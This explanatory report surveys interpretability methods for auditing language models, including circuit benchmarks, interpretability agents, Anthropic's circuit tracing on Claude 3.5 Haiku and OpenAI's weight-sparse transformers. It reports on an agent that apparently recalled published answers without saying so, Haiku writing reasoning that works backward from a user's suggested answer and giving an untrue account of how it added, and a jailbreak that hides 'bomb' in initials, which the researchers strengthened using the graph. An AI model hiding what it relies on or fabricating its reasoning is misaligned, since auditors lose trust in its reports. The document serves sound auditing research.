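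In a test on a small model, the estimates were typically about twice the true effects and explained only 27% of their variation. The method still recovered known circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. A later refinement, integrated gradients, averages the slope at several points along the way. In the invented example, the slopes at five evenly spaced points are 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, which average to the correct value of 1.

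### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers had often tested such methods on different tasks with different scores, and some used human-found circuits as the answer key, although those may contain mistakes. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. In its first part, a method ranks a model's connections by importance. The benchmark then builds circuits of increasing size from the top of the ranking and measures the faithfulness of each:

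faithfulness = (circuit's score − fully ablated model's score) / (whole model's score − fully ablated model's score)

A perfect match gives 1. The table shows the distance from 1, averaged over circuit sizes, so lower is better.

| Task | Model | Random ranking | Simple gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Choosing the right name | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
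| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Simple multiple choice | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Easy science questions | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Hard science questions | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

The circuits match the 8-billion-weight model closely on the naming task and arithmetic, and less well on school science questions, which are closer to what people ask a model. Integrated gradients did best on average across all the models. Exact patching was too slow for the larger models, and it did not always do best where the researchers could run it. On the naming task in a small Qwen model, it scored 0.49 and integrated gradients scored 0.02, where lower is better. Exact patching may have done worse because its slow runs left time for fewer examples. It also tests connections one at a time, and removing many together can have a different effect.

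The second part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular quantity. One task follows up the Chinchilla result with simple questions about the colours of objects. If a model first works out the position of the right answer and then looks up its label, swapping the stored position between two prompts should change the answer predictably. In three models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, swapping at each model's best layer produced the predicted answer 91% to 100% of the time. The smallest model answered all the original questions correctly, so the skill that the 7-billion-weight Chinchilla lacked does not require a large model.

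Other searches in the second part were less successful. The researchers looked for a "carry the one" signal in two-digit addition and found only faint signs of it in Llama and none in Google's Gemma 2. Sparse autoencoder features were no better than the raw entries of the activation vectors at locating known quantities. This part of the benchmark excludes every prompt the model gets wrong, so a method can score well without explaining any failures.

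*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition on the benchmark in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. Combining several rankings helped, as did discarding connections whose effect changed sign between samples. But on Llama's multiple-choice questions, where lower is better, the entry that discarded these connections scored 0.45, far worse than the simple gradient method's 0.09.

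### Agents that explain circuits

Circuit search produces a list of parts and connections, but somebody still has to work out what each part does. Researchers now give this job to agents, language models that can run experiments and decide what to try next. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built one from Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 Anthropic model. They gave it the components of a published circuit and 20 example prompts. For each component, the agent examined attention patterns and patching results, proposed hypotheses, and wrote new prompts to test them, using about 14 tool calls. A final step grouped the components by function.

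The agent's explanations of six published circuits seemed competitive with those of human experts. Haklay and colleagues then found several reasons to distrust that result.

The agent may have been able to give the answers before it ran any experiments. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the naming circuit without having it run experiments, it listed specific heads and their roles. While working as an agent, it never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations did not use the published terms, so the problem was hard to detect from its reports. For another circuit, it could guess a method close to the published one.

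The researchers tested whether the agent used its evidence by mixing randomly shuffled data into its experimental results. Accuracy barely fell until the shuffled share exceeded 70%, then dropped substantially. The drop shows that the agent did not rely on memory alone. Its steady accuracy below 70% could have come from memory or from real patterns still visible through the noise.

The human answers were not fully reliable either, so an agent could lose marks for a correct finding. For example, earlier researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, as attending to the previous token, but on 150 ordinary texts that token got the most attention only 42% of the time.

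A simpler system, which read a fixed set of results once and ran no experiments of its own, did about as well as the agent. Either the agent's experiments added little, or the scoring could not detect what they added because it compared only the final explanations.

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no human answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. By this measure, the agent's groupings were better than random on average but worse than the human ones on all five tasks tested. The test checks only whether heads belong together, so an agent could group them correctly and still misdescribe what they do.

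*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) reduced the risk of recall by using 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs. It left out the naming task because agents might remember it. The best agents chose the right one of five broad roles for 79% of components and described the overall task correctly for 83% of circuits. These figures somewhat overstate the agents' ability, because always choosing the most common role would have scored 44% and the circuits averaged only two components. The best score for detailed descriptions was 0.59 out of 1.

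The stronger agents usually formed sensible hypotheses but had more trouble testing them. They planned incomplete tests, wrote code that failed, or left questions unresolved. In an arithmetic circuit from Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained model, the best agent explained 8 of 10 components correctly. The circuit had already been published, so here too the agent may have recalled the findings.

Agents can also check others' research. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an agent that reads the write-up of an interpretability study and runs its code. Across 30 pieces of research by humans and AI agents, the agent found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed.

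### What automation saves

Automation has removed most of the work of finding which connections matter for a chosen behaviour. A few model runs per prompt can now replace tens of thousands, with good results on simple tasks. Agents also save researchers much of the time they would spend making a first guess at what each component does.

Checking those guesses still takes a lot of work. Newer agents will probably write better code, but their training data will also include more of the published circuits, which makes tests based on old results less informative. A faster search also doesn't show whether an explanation holds beyond the prompts it was based on. Lieberum and colleagues found the limits of their explanation by thinking of new answer labels and testing them.

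For an audit, the main difficulty is preparing for the circuit search. The search needs a set of prompts that produce the behaviour, a contrasting set that does not, and a score that distinguishes the two. An auditor looking for a hidden behaviour starts with none of these, and finding the prompts is already much of the audit.

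## Tracing single answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method that needs only one prompt and one word of the model's answer, whereas an automated circuit search needs a set of prompts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic was then selling to the public. The units in the explanations are features learned by a successor to the sparse autoencoder.

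### Sparse autoencoders

An activation is a vector in which many features overlap, because of superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that tries to separate them. Its encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list of feature strengths f₁ to f_N, with negative values set to zero. Its decoder gives each feature a direction d and adds the directions up to rebuild the activation:

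rebuilt x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_N d_N

Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to minimise

‖x − rebuilt x‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N)

The left-hand term is the rebuilding error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which charges for every active feature. Suppose λ is 0.1, and the network can rebuild an activation from two features with strengths 3 and 4, leaving an error of 0.5. The total cost is 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2. Ten features with strength 1.5 each might cut the error to 0.1, but they would cost 0.1 + 1.5 = 1.6, so training favours the two. (The directions have a fixed length. Otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by using tiny strengths and very long directions.)

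No one specifies the network's features in advance, so researchers work out what a feature stands for by reading the passages on which it is strongest. For example, Haiku has features that respond most strongly to the word "preeclampsia", the name of a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The same features were active when a prompt described a patient with typical symptoms but never named the condition.

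The *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic's index of its interpretability research, lists the company's first sparse autoencoder paper under October 2023. The paper was about a one-layer transformer, and the work on Claude 3 Sonnet followed seven months later.

### From autoencoders to a replacement model

A sparse autoencoder shows what an activation contains, but not how the model computes the next activation. An MLP's neurons are nonlinear, so one feature's effect on a later feature depends on what else is active. A transcoder avoids this problem by learning to predict the MLP's output from its input, again using only a few active features. Each active feature adds its own contribution to the output.

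Ameisen and colleagues used a *cross-layer* transcoder. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

predicted MLP output at layer ℓ = W₁→ℓ a₁ + W₂→ℓ a₂ + … + Wℓ→ℓ aℓ

Here aₖ is the list of feature strengths at layer k, and Wₖ→ℓ holds the directions those features write at layer ℓ. Training minimises the prediction error, summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The penalty levels off as a feature gets stronger, so it is closer to a count of the active features than to a sum of their strengths.

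Features in a cross-layer transcoder write to many layers in order to shorten the explanation. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a transcoder with separate features for each layer produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features that passed the same information along. The cross-layer version replaced this chain with features in layer 1, but it did not show that features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other from layer to layer, as the longer explanation did.

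Replacing every MLP with the transcoder's predictions produces what Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement's most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time. The test left out the easiest tokens by using only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The 50% figure does not apply to Haiku. Haiku's largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its normalised prediction error was 21.7%, compared with about 11.5% for the 18-layer model.

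A model that gives a different answer half the time is a poor basis for explaining the original, so the researchers build a *local* replacement model for each prompt. They add the transcoder's errors back in as fixed corrections, and fix the attention patterns and layer normalisation scales at their values from the original run. The local model then reproduces the original's output exactly. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

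### Attribution graphs

With these quantities fixed, the influence of one feature on another is a simple multiplication, and the researchers can draw the whole computation as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features at each token position, the possible next tokens, and the corrections, which appear as *error nodes*. An edge shows how much one node directly contributes to another:

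edge = strength of the source feature × fixed weight from source to target

A feature's total input is the sum of the edges leading into it. If a "Texas" feature receives 3 from "Dallas" and −1 from an error node, its total input is 2. The researchers can trace the 3 back further but not the −1, because an error node has no edges leading into it.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is to prune the graph. An algorithm scales the edges into each node so that their sizes add up to one, then multiplies the scaled sizes along every path to the answer. A path with edges of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 counts for 0.1. The algorithm keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence, which typically removes nine nodes out of ten. On one acronym prompt, this left 55 nodes.

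Researchers then group related nodes by hand, because features are often narrower than the concepts people want to discuss. In a prompt about "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to "Digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

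The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and the researchers test it by changing features in that model. To suppress a group of features, they usually set them to negative values, because setting them to zero often has too little effect. If the graph has an edge from A to B, suppressing A will nearly always reduce B, since the edge was calculated from the same weights. The effects further on, especially on the model's answer, are more informative. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change and got much worse over many layers.

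### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or through a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas". Features for "capital" activate a group that the researchers labelled "say a capital", because it raises the scores of capital cities in general. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups both activate "say Austin", which raises the score of the answer. The graph also has direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model uses both the two-step route and a shortcut.

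Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" almost unchanged. The model then named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

The best evidence comes from swapping features between prompts. Lindsey and colleagues ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce that answer. Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, although the researchers had to strengthen the inserted features.

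An auditor could have learned some of this by testing the model on small towns in Texas, where a model that had only memorised sentences about large cities would probably fail. But if the model passed, the auditor still would not know which route it took for Dallas, or that it used both. The swap also shows that a model can use an intermediate conclusion it never writes down, which matters if the conclusion is something like "this is a test".

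### Adding 36 and 59

For "36+59=", the graph contains two main routes that run in parallel.

| Route | What it takes from 59 | How it combines the numbers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough size | near 57 | something near 36 plus something near 60 | near 92 |
| Last digit | ends in 9 | ends in 6 plus ends in 9 | ends in 5 |

Only 95 ends in 5 and lies within five of 92, so neither route has to compute the whole sum exactly.

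The features in the "how it combines" column act like entries in an addition table, and there is a mathematical reason for them. Before the nonlinear step, a feature's input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second. It follows that

input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)

If each number adds to a feature's input separately, the feature's inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A feature for "the sum is 5" would need large inputs for the first pair of sums, so it would also get a large input for at least one of the second pair and be active where the sum isn't 5. The network therefore cannot go from the two numbers to their sum in a single step, and first needs features for particular combinations of numbers.

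Addition is unusually easy to check because the researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and record when each feature was active. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. Suppressing the features for the final 9 didn't fit this pattern, because the model answered 91, whereas 6 plus 6 would give 92. When they suppressed the table entry for 6 and 9, the answers spread over about five numbers, as expected if the rough-size route was still working.

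The same table entry is also active in text that contains no sums, where few people testing the model's arithmetic would have thought to look. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps predict the year of publication, 1995, because adding the journal's volume number to 1959 gives the year. Replacing the entry with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

When asked how it got 95, Haiku replied that it added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the graph contains no sign of it. The researchers also traced the answer in the conversation where they asked this question and found the same features as before. They think the model learned to describe arithmetic from people's descriptions, but learned to do arithmetic separately, through training on the answers. This mistaken account is harmless, but it means that an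 auditor can't settle how a model reached an answer by asking it.

The graph may not be the best description of the addition either. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometry, much as the small modular addition network does. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen cite this work in their part of a joint report by researchers from five organisations. Transcoders can "shatter" such a structure into many separate table entries. Both descriptions may predict the same answers, but the helix covers all the sums at once.

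The researchers also made mistakes when they labelled addition features from passages of text alone. They thought the entry for 6 and 9 was a feature for any sum ending in 5, and found the mistake only when they checked the full set of 10,000 sums. There is no such complete set for features related to refusing harmful requests.

### Rhymes, names, hints and refusals

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for rhyming couplets. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, they set out to show that the model does not plan ahead. One couplet began with a line ending in "grab it". Before Haiku began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, and the line it wrote ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".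 In 25 other poems, they inserted features for a word they chose, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Haiku does not always plan or because the transcoder lacks the features.

Another study examined why Haiku invents answers. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Haiku answers basketball, but for Michael Batkin it answers that it doesn't know. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default in conversations with a user, and features for familiar names suppress it. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a sport, such as chess. Haiku also wrongly credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper. This seems to have happened because his name was familiar enough to weaken the "can't answer" features,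 even though the model lacked the answer. This account is incomplete, because activating the "unknown name" features for Jordan was not enough to make the model decline to answer.

The study most relevant to audits concerns written reasoning. The researchers asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and told it that a person had worked out the answer as 4. Haiku can't calculate this cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the graph showed that it got this number by dividing the suggested answer, 4, by 5. When the researchers changed the suggestion, Haiku changed its written reasoning to reach the new answer. On a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can calculate, changing the suggestion made no difference to the result.

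Changing the suggestion is a black-box test that would have exposed the problem without a graph. The graph also shows how the model arrived at 0.8. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they already had a clear guess about what they would find, which an auditor often lacks.

In one case, a graph did suggest a new weakness. The researchers used a jailbreak that hid the word "bomb" in the initials of other words. Haiku began to comply, then refused when it started a new sentence. The graph linked this refusal to features that mark the start of a sentence. So the researchers told the model not to use punctuation, and the jailbreak became somewhat more effective.

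### How often it works and what it costs

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases all come from that quarter, and even these graphs cover only a small part of what the model computes. A trained researcher can often spot the key mechanism in a graph within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one to two hours. Follow-up experiments can take longer. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, each useful explanation takes roughly four to eight hours, not counting follow-up experiments. Most of the prompts contain only tens of words, while a current model may write thousands before it answers.

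Researchers also have to train the transcoder, but only once for each model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one for an open model with 9 billion weights would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

A low success rate makes it hard to conclude anything from a search that finds nothing. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous mechanism, and that a graph would reveal such a mechanism a quarter of the time. If the graph shows nothing, the probability falls only to

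0.10 × 0.75 / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 7.7%

Lindsey and colleagues reach the same conclusion without giving numbers. They warn of "a very significant likelihood" that their method would miss the computation that matters for safety, and say that finding no problem should change an auditor's opinion only modestly.

### What the graphs leave out

Some of the failures come from the method's design, and the largest gap is in explaining attention. A graph shows what information moved between positions, but it is built with the attention pattern taken as given, so it cannot show why the model attended to one position and not another. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. Their graph traced the answer "B" to features that are active on the correct option, but did not show how the model identified that option as correct. The older study of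 Chinchilla had examined how attention heads find the right label, so the newer method explains less about this kind of question.

Holding attention fixed can reverse a result. In the jailbreak case, the researchers switched off the features for the start of a sentence. The model refused directly when they held attention patterns fixed, but went on complying when they let the patterns change.

Error nodes are another obstacle. Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the spelling of a request for malware, and Haiku refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. The transcoder learns from ordinary text and predicts badly on unusual text, which an auditor looking for rare triggers will often be studying.

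The graphs also show only active features, but an answer may depend on a feature that failed to activate. The researchers found the Batkin mechanism by comparing two prompts, one with a familiar name and one without. An auditor with a single suspicious answer would not know which of the millions of inactive features to consider.

Each graph covers one prompt. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen compare it to an "execution trace", a record of what a program did on one run. A graph can show how the model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds other numbers. To find out whether a mechanism is general, researchers have to build more graphs or test the mechanism on other prompts, as they did with the journal reference.

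Finally, the transcoder may reach the right output through different steps from the model's. The sparsity penalty makes this more likely because it discourages active features. Suppose the model computes B from A, and then C from B. A cross-layer transcoder can reduce its penalty by leaving out the feature for B and having the feature for A write B's later effects directly. The graph then goes from A to C with no intermediate step. An auditor should therefore have more confidence in a step that appears in the graph and that an intervention confirms than in the absence of a step.

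### Replications and extensions

Other groups could soon try the method themselves. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library in May and a website where anyone can make graphs of open models. By the time of the joint report, users had made more than 7,000 graphs. Goodfire and the non-profit research group EleutherAI each wrote their own versions. According to the joint report, these efforts reproduced many of the original findings, in graphs that were generally sensible but had gaps and some parts nobody could interpret. Most of the models were much smaller than Haiku, and the behaviours were simpler.

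Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* is a useful check because researchers already partly understood the mechanism. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied how GPT-2 small completes the dates of a war, a task that researchers also used to test ACDC. They found MLP neurons that raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower those of earlier ones. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features, which matched 59% of the model's tokens. It then built one graph, for a prompt that said a war began in 1711 and left the model to fill in the last two digits of the year it ended.

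Many of the features were relevant. One of the most influential was active before later years in lists of dates, including a date in Roman numerals. But its effect on the answer hardly depended on the starting year, so it would raise the score of 62 even after a war that began in 1790. Another feature contributed only when the starting year was 1711. One of the 15 most influential features favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. An unexpected feature favoured even years after odd ones. In ordinary text, it was active at the "and" in "pros and cons", and Goodfire suggests that it represents opposites in general.

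Goodfire concluded that the method finds meaningful features without the laborious experiments of the earlier study, but gives a less clean overall picture. This may be partly because Goodfire used a single prompt, while Hanna, Liu and Variengien chose their neurons by their effect across many prompts. Someone with only the graph would have had trouble recovering the simple rule that the earlier study found.

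The joint report also found that cross-layer transcoders generally did better than single-layer ones, though not dramatically. One experiment trained a set of GPT-2 transcoders further to bring the replacement model's output probabilities closer to the original's. The match improved, but the graphs became slightly less complete. The share of influence they could trace through features, without passing through error nodes, fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

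It is also unclear whether transcoders are worth training. In the original tests, they clearly outperformed the model's own neurons on measures of interpretability and completeness. The later result by Arora, Wu and colleagues on the sparsity of neurons weakens the case for transcoders, and neurons, unlike transcoders, have no prediction error.

In July 2025, Anthropic's researchers extended the graphs to cover attention. A head's queries and keys are each a sum over features, so researchers can divide an attention score among pairs of features. The number of pairs makes this difficult. With 235 active features at each of two positions, a single head has up to 235² pairs, or about 55,000. According to the joint report, nobody had yet reproduced this extension on open models.

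## Training a transformer with few connections so that it can be explained

The transcoders used on Claude 3.5 Haiku approximate a trained model, and an auditor can't always tell whether a step in the explanation comes from the model or from the approximation. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. Each neuron has so few connections that people can sometimes draw the whole circuit for a task.

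### Forcing weights to zero

In an ordinary, "dense" transformer, every MLP neuron can read from and write to every entry, or channel, of the residual stream. With thousands of connections per neuron, training can spread one concept over many channels and use each channel for many concepts. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes sparse models with only a few dozen connections per neuron, so training can do much less of this.

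Training follows the usual procedure, except that after each update the algorithm keeps the weights furthest from zero in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. If half the weights are kept, a matrix containing 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and −0.1 becomes 0.9, −0.7, 0 and 0. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough. The share of weights kept starts at 100% and usually falls over the first half of training, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models.

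Sparse autoencoders and transcoders instead limit the number of features active at once. Their features can still have many weak connections to one another, which is why each Haiku graph covers only one prompt, whereas a weight-sparse circuit can cover every prompt in a task.

### Isolating the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. Each node in their circuits is a single neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a read from or write to the residual stream, and each edge is one nonzero weight. These units are much finer than the whole attention heads in the GPT-2 naming circuit.

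To find a circuit, a pruning algorithm gives every node an on-off switch and trains the switches while leaving the model's weights alone. It minimises

task loss + c × (number of nodes left on)

where c is a fixed charge per node. The team looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. A node that is off keeps its average value over all the training text. This removes more information than the GPT-2 study's averages over sentences of one form, so the circuit has to do more of the work.

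Reaching the target loss shows that the circuit is sufficient for the task. To test whether it is also necessary, the researchers switched off the circuit's nodes and left the rest of the model running. Performance collapsed, which would not have happened if the model had a full set of backup components like those in GPT-2 small.

### Closing a string with the right quotation mark

In one task, the model has to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works like this:

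1. The token for the opening mark, either `("` or `('`, writes to the residual stream.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP read it. The *detector* is positive for both kinds of mark. The *classifier* is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. At the last token of the string, one attention head in a later layer looks for positions where the detector is positive. It therefore attends to the opening mark and ignores the text in between.
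4. The head copies the classifier's value to the last position. A positive value raises the score of `")`, and a negative value raises the score of `')`.

The head's query seems to be the same whatever the text says. When the researchers fixed the query at a constant value across all kinds of training text, prediction error rose less than a fifth as much as when they set it to zero.

This explanation covers everything the circuit needs for the task, including the MLP, which the GPT-2 study had left unexplained. It doesn't cover everything these parts do. The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9. The other 32 presumably matter for other text, where some of the circuit's nodes have additional meanings.

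### Counting brackets, and two failures

Another task asks whether a list should end with `]` or, if it is a list inside a list, with `]]`. The model needs to know how deeply the brackets are nested. In the circuit, a channel detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages it over all the tokens so far:

depth signal = number of opening brackets / number of tokens

A second head favours `]]` when the signal exceeds a threshold. An average is a poor way to count because it also depends on the length of the text. The table uses invented numbers and a threshold of 0.07 to show the problem.

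| Prompt | Opening brackets | Tokens | Signal | Predicted ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | `]` |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]]` |
| Simple list after a comment with a stray `[` | 2 | 25 | 0.08 | `]]` (wrong) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 50 | 0.04 | `]` (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted both failures from the circuit, and both occurred. The long-list failure also occurred in the full, unpruned model and in dense models of similar capability. These correct predictions are the study's most useful result for auditors. Without the circuit, a tester might still have tried long lists, but would have had less reason to put an unmatched bracket in a comment.

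The bracket circuit is less tidy than the quotation circuit. Its simplified version has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but the researchers got there by removing parts they judged redundant and rescaling others by hand. They left out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons, which have 1,217 connections between them. They could only partly explain the circuit for a third task, tracking whether a variable holds a set or a string. They had chosen all three circuits because the circuits looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

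### Smaller circuits, weaker models

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with the same prediction error on ordinary code and found that the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. Matching the error matters, since a weaker model might have simpler circuits just because it does less.

Setting more weights to zero in a model of a given size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model wider improves this trade-off. With the same number of nonzero weights, a wider model has fewer connections per neuron and more ways to arrange them, and it makes better predictions with smaller circuits. But Gao and colleagues say it remains a challenge to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

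A harder problem to solve is that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. AI chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on its block-multiplying circuits, but only about 60 trillion on the rest of the chip. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues argue that even purpose-built hardware could not close the gap. They do not expect anyone to train a leading model this way.

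### Whether pruning finds the model's own circuit

A small circuit that performs a task might not be the one the model uses. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) checked this in two-layer sparse models trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models' circuits were clearly smaller than a dense model's, as OpenAI had found. On the third, the difference was smaller and appeared in only two of the sparse models.

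Drori then gave the pruning algorithm a nonsense task. After an opening such as "when rita went to the woods," the correct next word was "when" for a female name and "is" for a male one. No model would have learned this rule from stories, yet pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The real version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. In other circuits, some nodes responded to different things after the rest of the model was switched off than they had before.

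Drori also ran a test that more closely resembles an audit. It used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the pronoun refers to the first name. Drori pruned a model using only sentences whose two names had different genders. A circuit can get these right by choosing the pronoun that matches the first name's gender or the one that doesn't match the second's. The full model was also right on 81% of sentences with two names of the same gender, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs found a circuit that followed the second rule and was almost always wrong on same-gender sentences. An auditor who trusted one of these circuits would have wrongly predicted that the full model almost always fails on those sentences.

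Drori blames the pruning method and does not conclude that sparse training is misguided. Part of the trouble may come from setting the unused nodes to zero, which Drori did because it gave smaller circuits. Setting them to their average values, as OpenAI did, might be more faithful, but the pronoun circuit then needed around 100 nodes. A commenter on the post suggests a stricter test, in which an opponent tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which unused nodes to switch off. A circuit that passes can't depend on a lucky combination of removals.

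These results cast more doubt on the sufficiency scores than on the bracket explanation, because the explanation's prediction about long lists was correct for the complete model.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) examines individual weights without first choosing a task. It sets each weight in a sample from OpenAI's model to zero and records which predictions change. A language model then writes a short rule describing where the weight matters, and the rule has to hold on new text. About 15% of the nonzero weights passed, compared with 1.5% in a small dense model trained on stories and 0.4% in Pythia-70M. Sparse training therefore helps a good deal, but most of the nonzero weights still have no reliable short description. Even a rule that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

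### Bridges to an ordinary model

An auditor usually has to examine a dense model that already exists. Gao and colleagues tried to connect such a model to a sparse one with *bridges*. A bridge sits before every attention and MLP layer. Its encoder turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and its decoder does the reverse. The researchers trained the sparse model and the bridges together. They also ran hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other, and trained them to give the same output as the dense model.

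The team tested this on a four-layer dense model. They found a channel in its sparse partner that distinguishes single from double quotation marks. They gave the dense model a string with a double mark, calculated how the sparse channel would change if the mark were single, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The probability that the dense model would close the string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar change to a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon also worked, but less well.

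Both channels were hand-picked, and the paper calls the results preliminary. The results show that the bridge can find a direction in the dense model that controls a behaviour, but not that the dense model computes its answer by the same steps as its sparse partner. An auditor would need evidence that the steps match to use the sparse circuit as an explanation of the dense model.

### Relevance to models in use

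One objection is that explaining a specially trained model reveals little about the one people use. Gao's note on kinds of sparsity calls the special training "a downside of our approach", which the team accepts because it makes the circuits clean. Gao and colleagues reply that sparse and dense models may learn similar circuits, so the sparse ones could show researchers what to look for in dense ones. As preliminary evidence, they report that sparse and dense models have difficulty predicting the same tokens, and that the overlap is about as large as between two dense models trained from different random starts. This is weak evidence because some tokens are hard for any model to predict, whatever its mechanism. The bracket failure that carried over to dense models is better evidence, but it is only one case.

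Comparing circuits directly is also difficult. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse models of about 416 million weights to choose steps in simple logical proofs. A dense model and a 75% sparse one seemed to use many of the same attention heads when a fixed rule broke ties between the heads' scores, but the overlap fell sharply when ties were broken at random. Connections between components overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than by chance.

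To save compute on leading models, Gao and colleagues also suggest training a bridged sparse model only on an important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal. This would suit an auditor who already knows which behaviour to study. Their larger aim is to fully explain a model about as capable as GPT-3. OpenAI says its results are "no guarantee" that the approach will extend to more capable systems.

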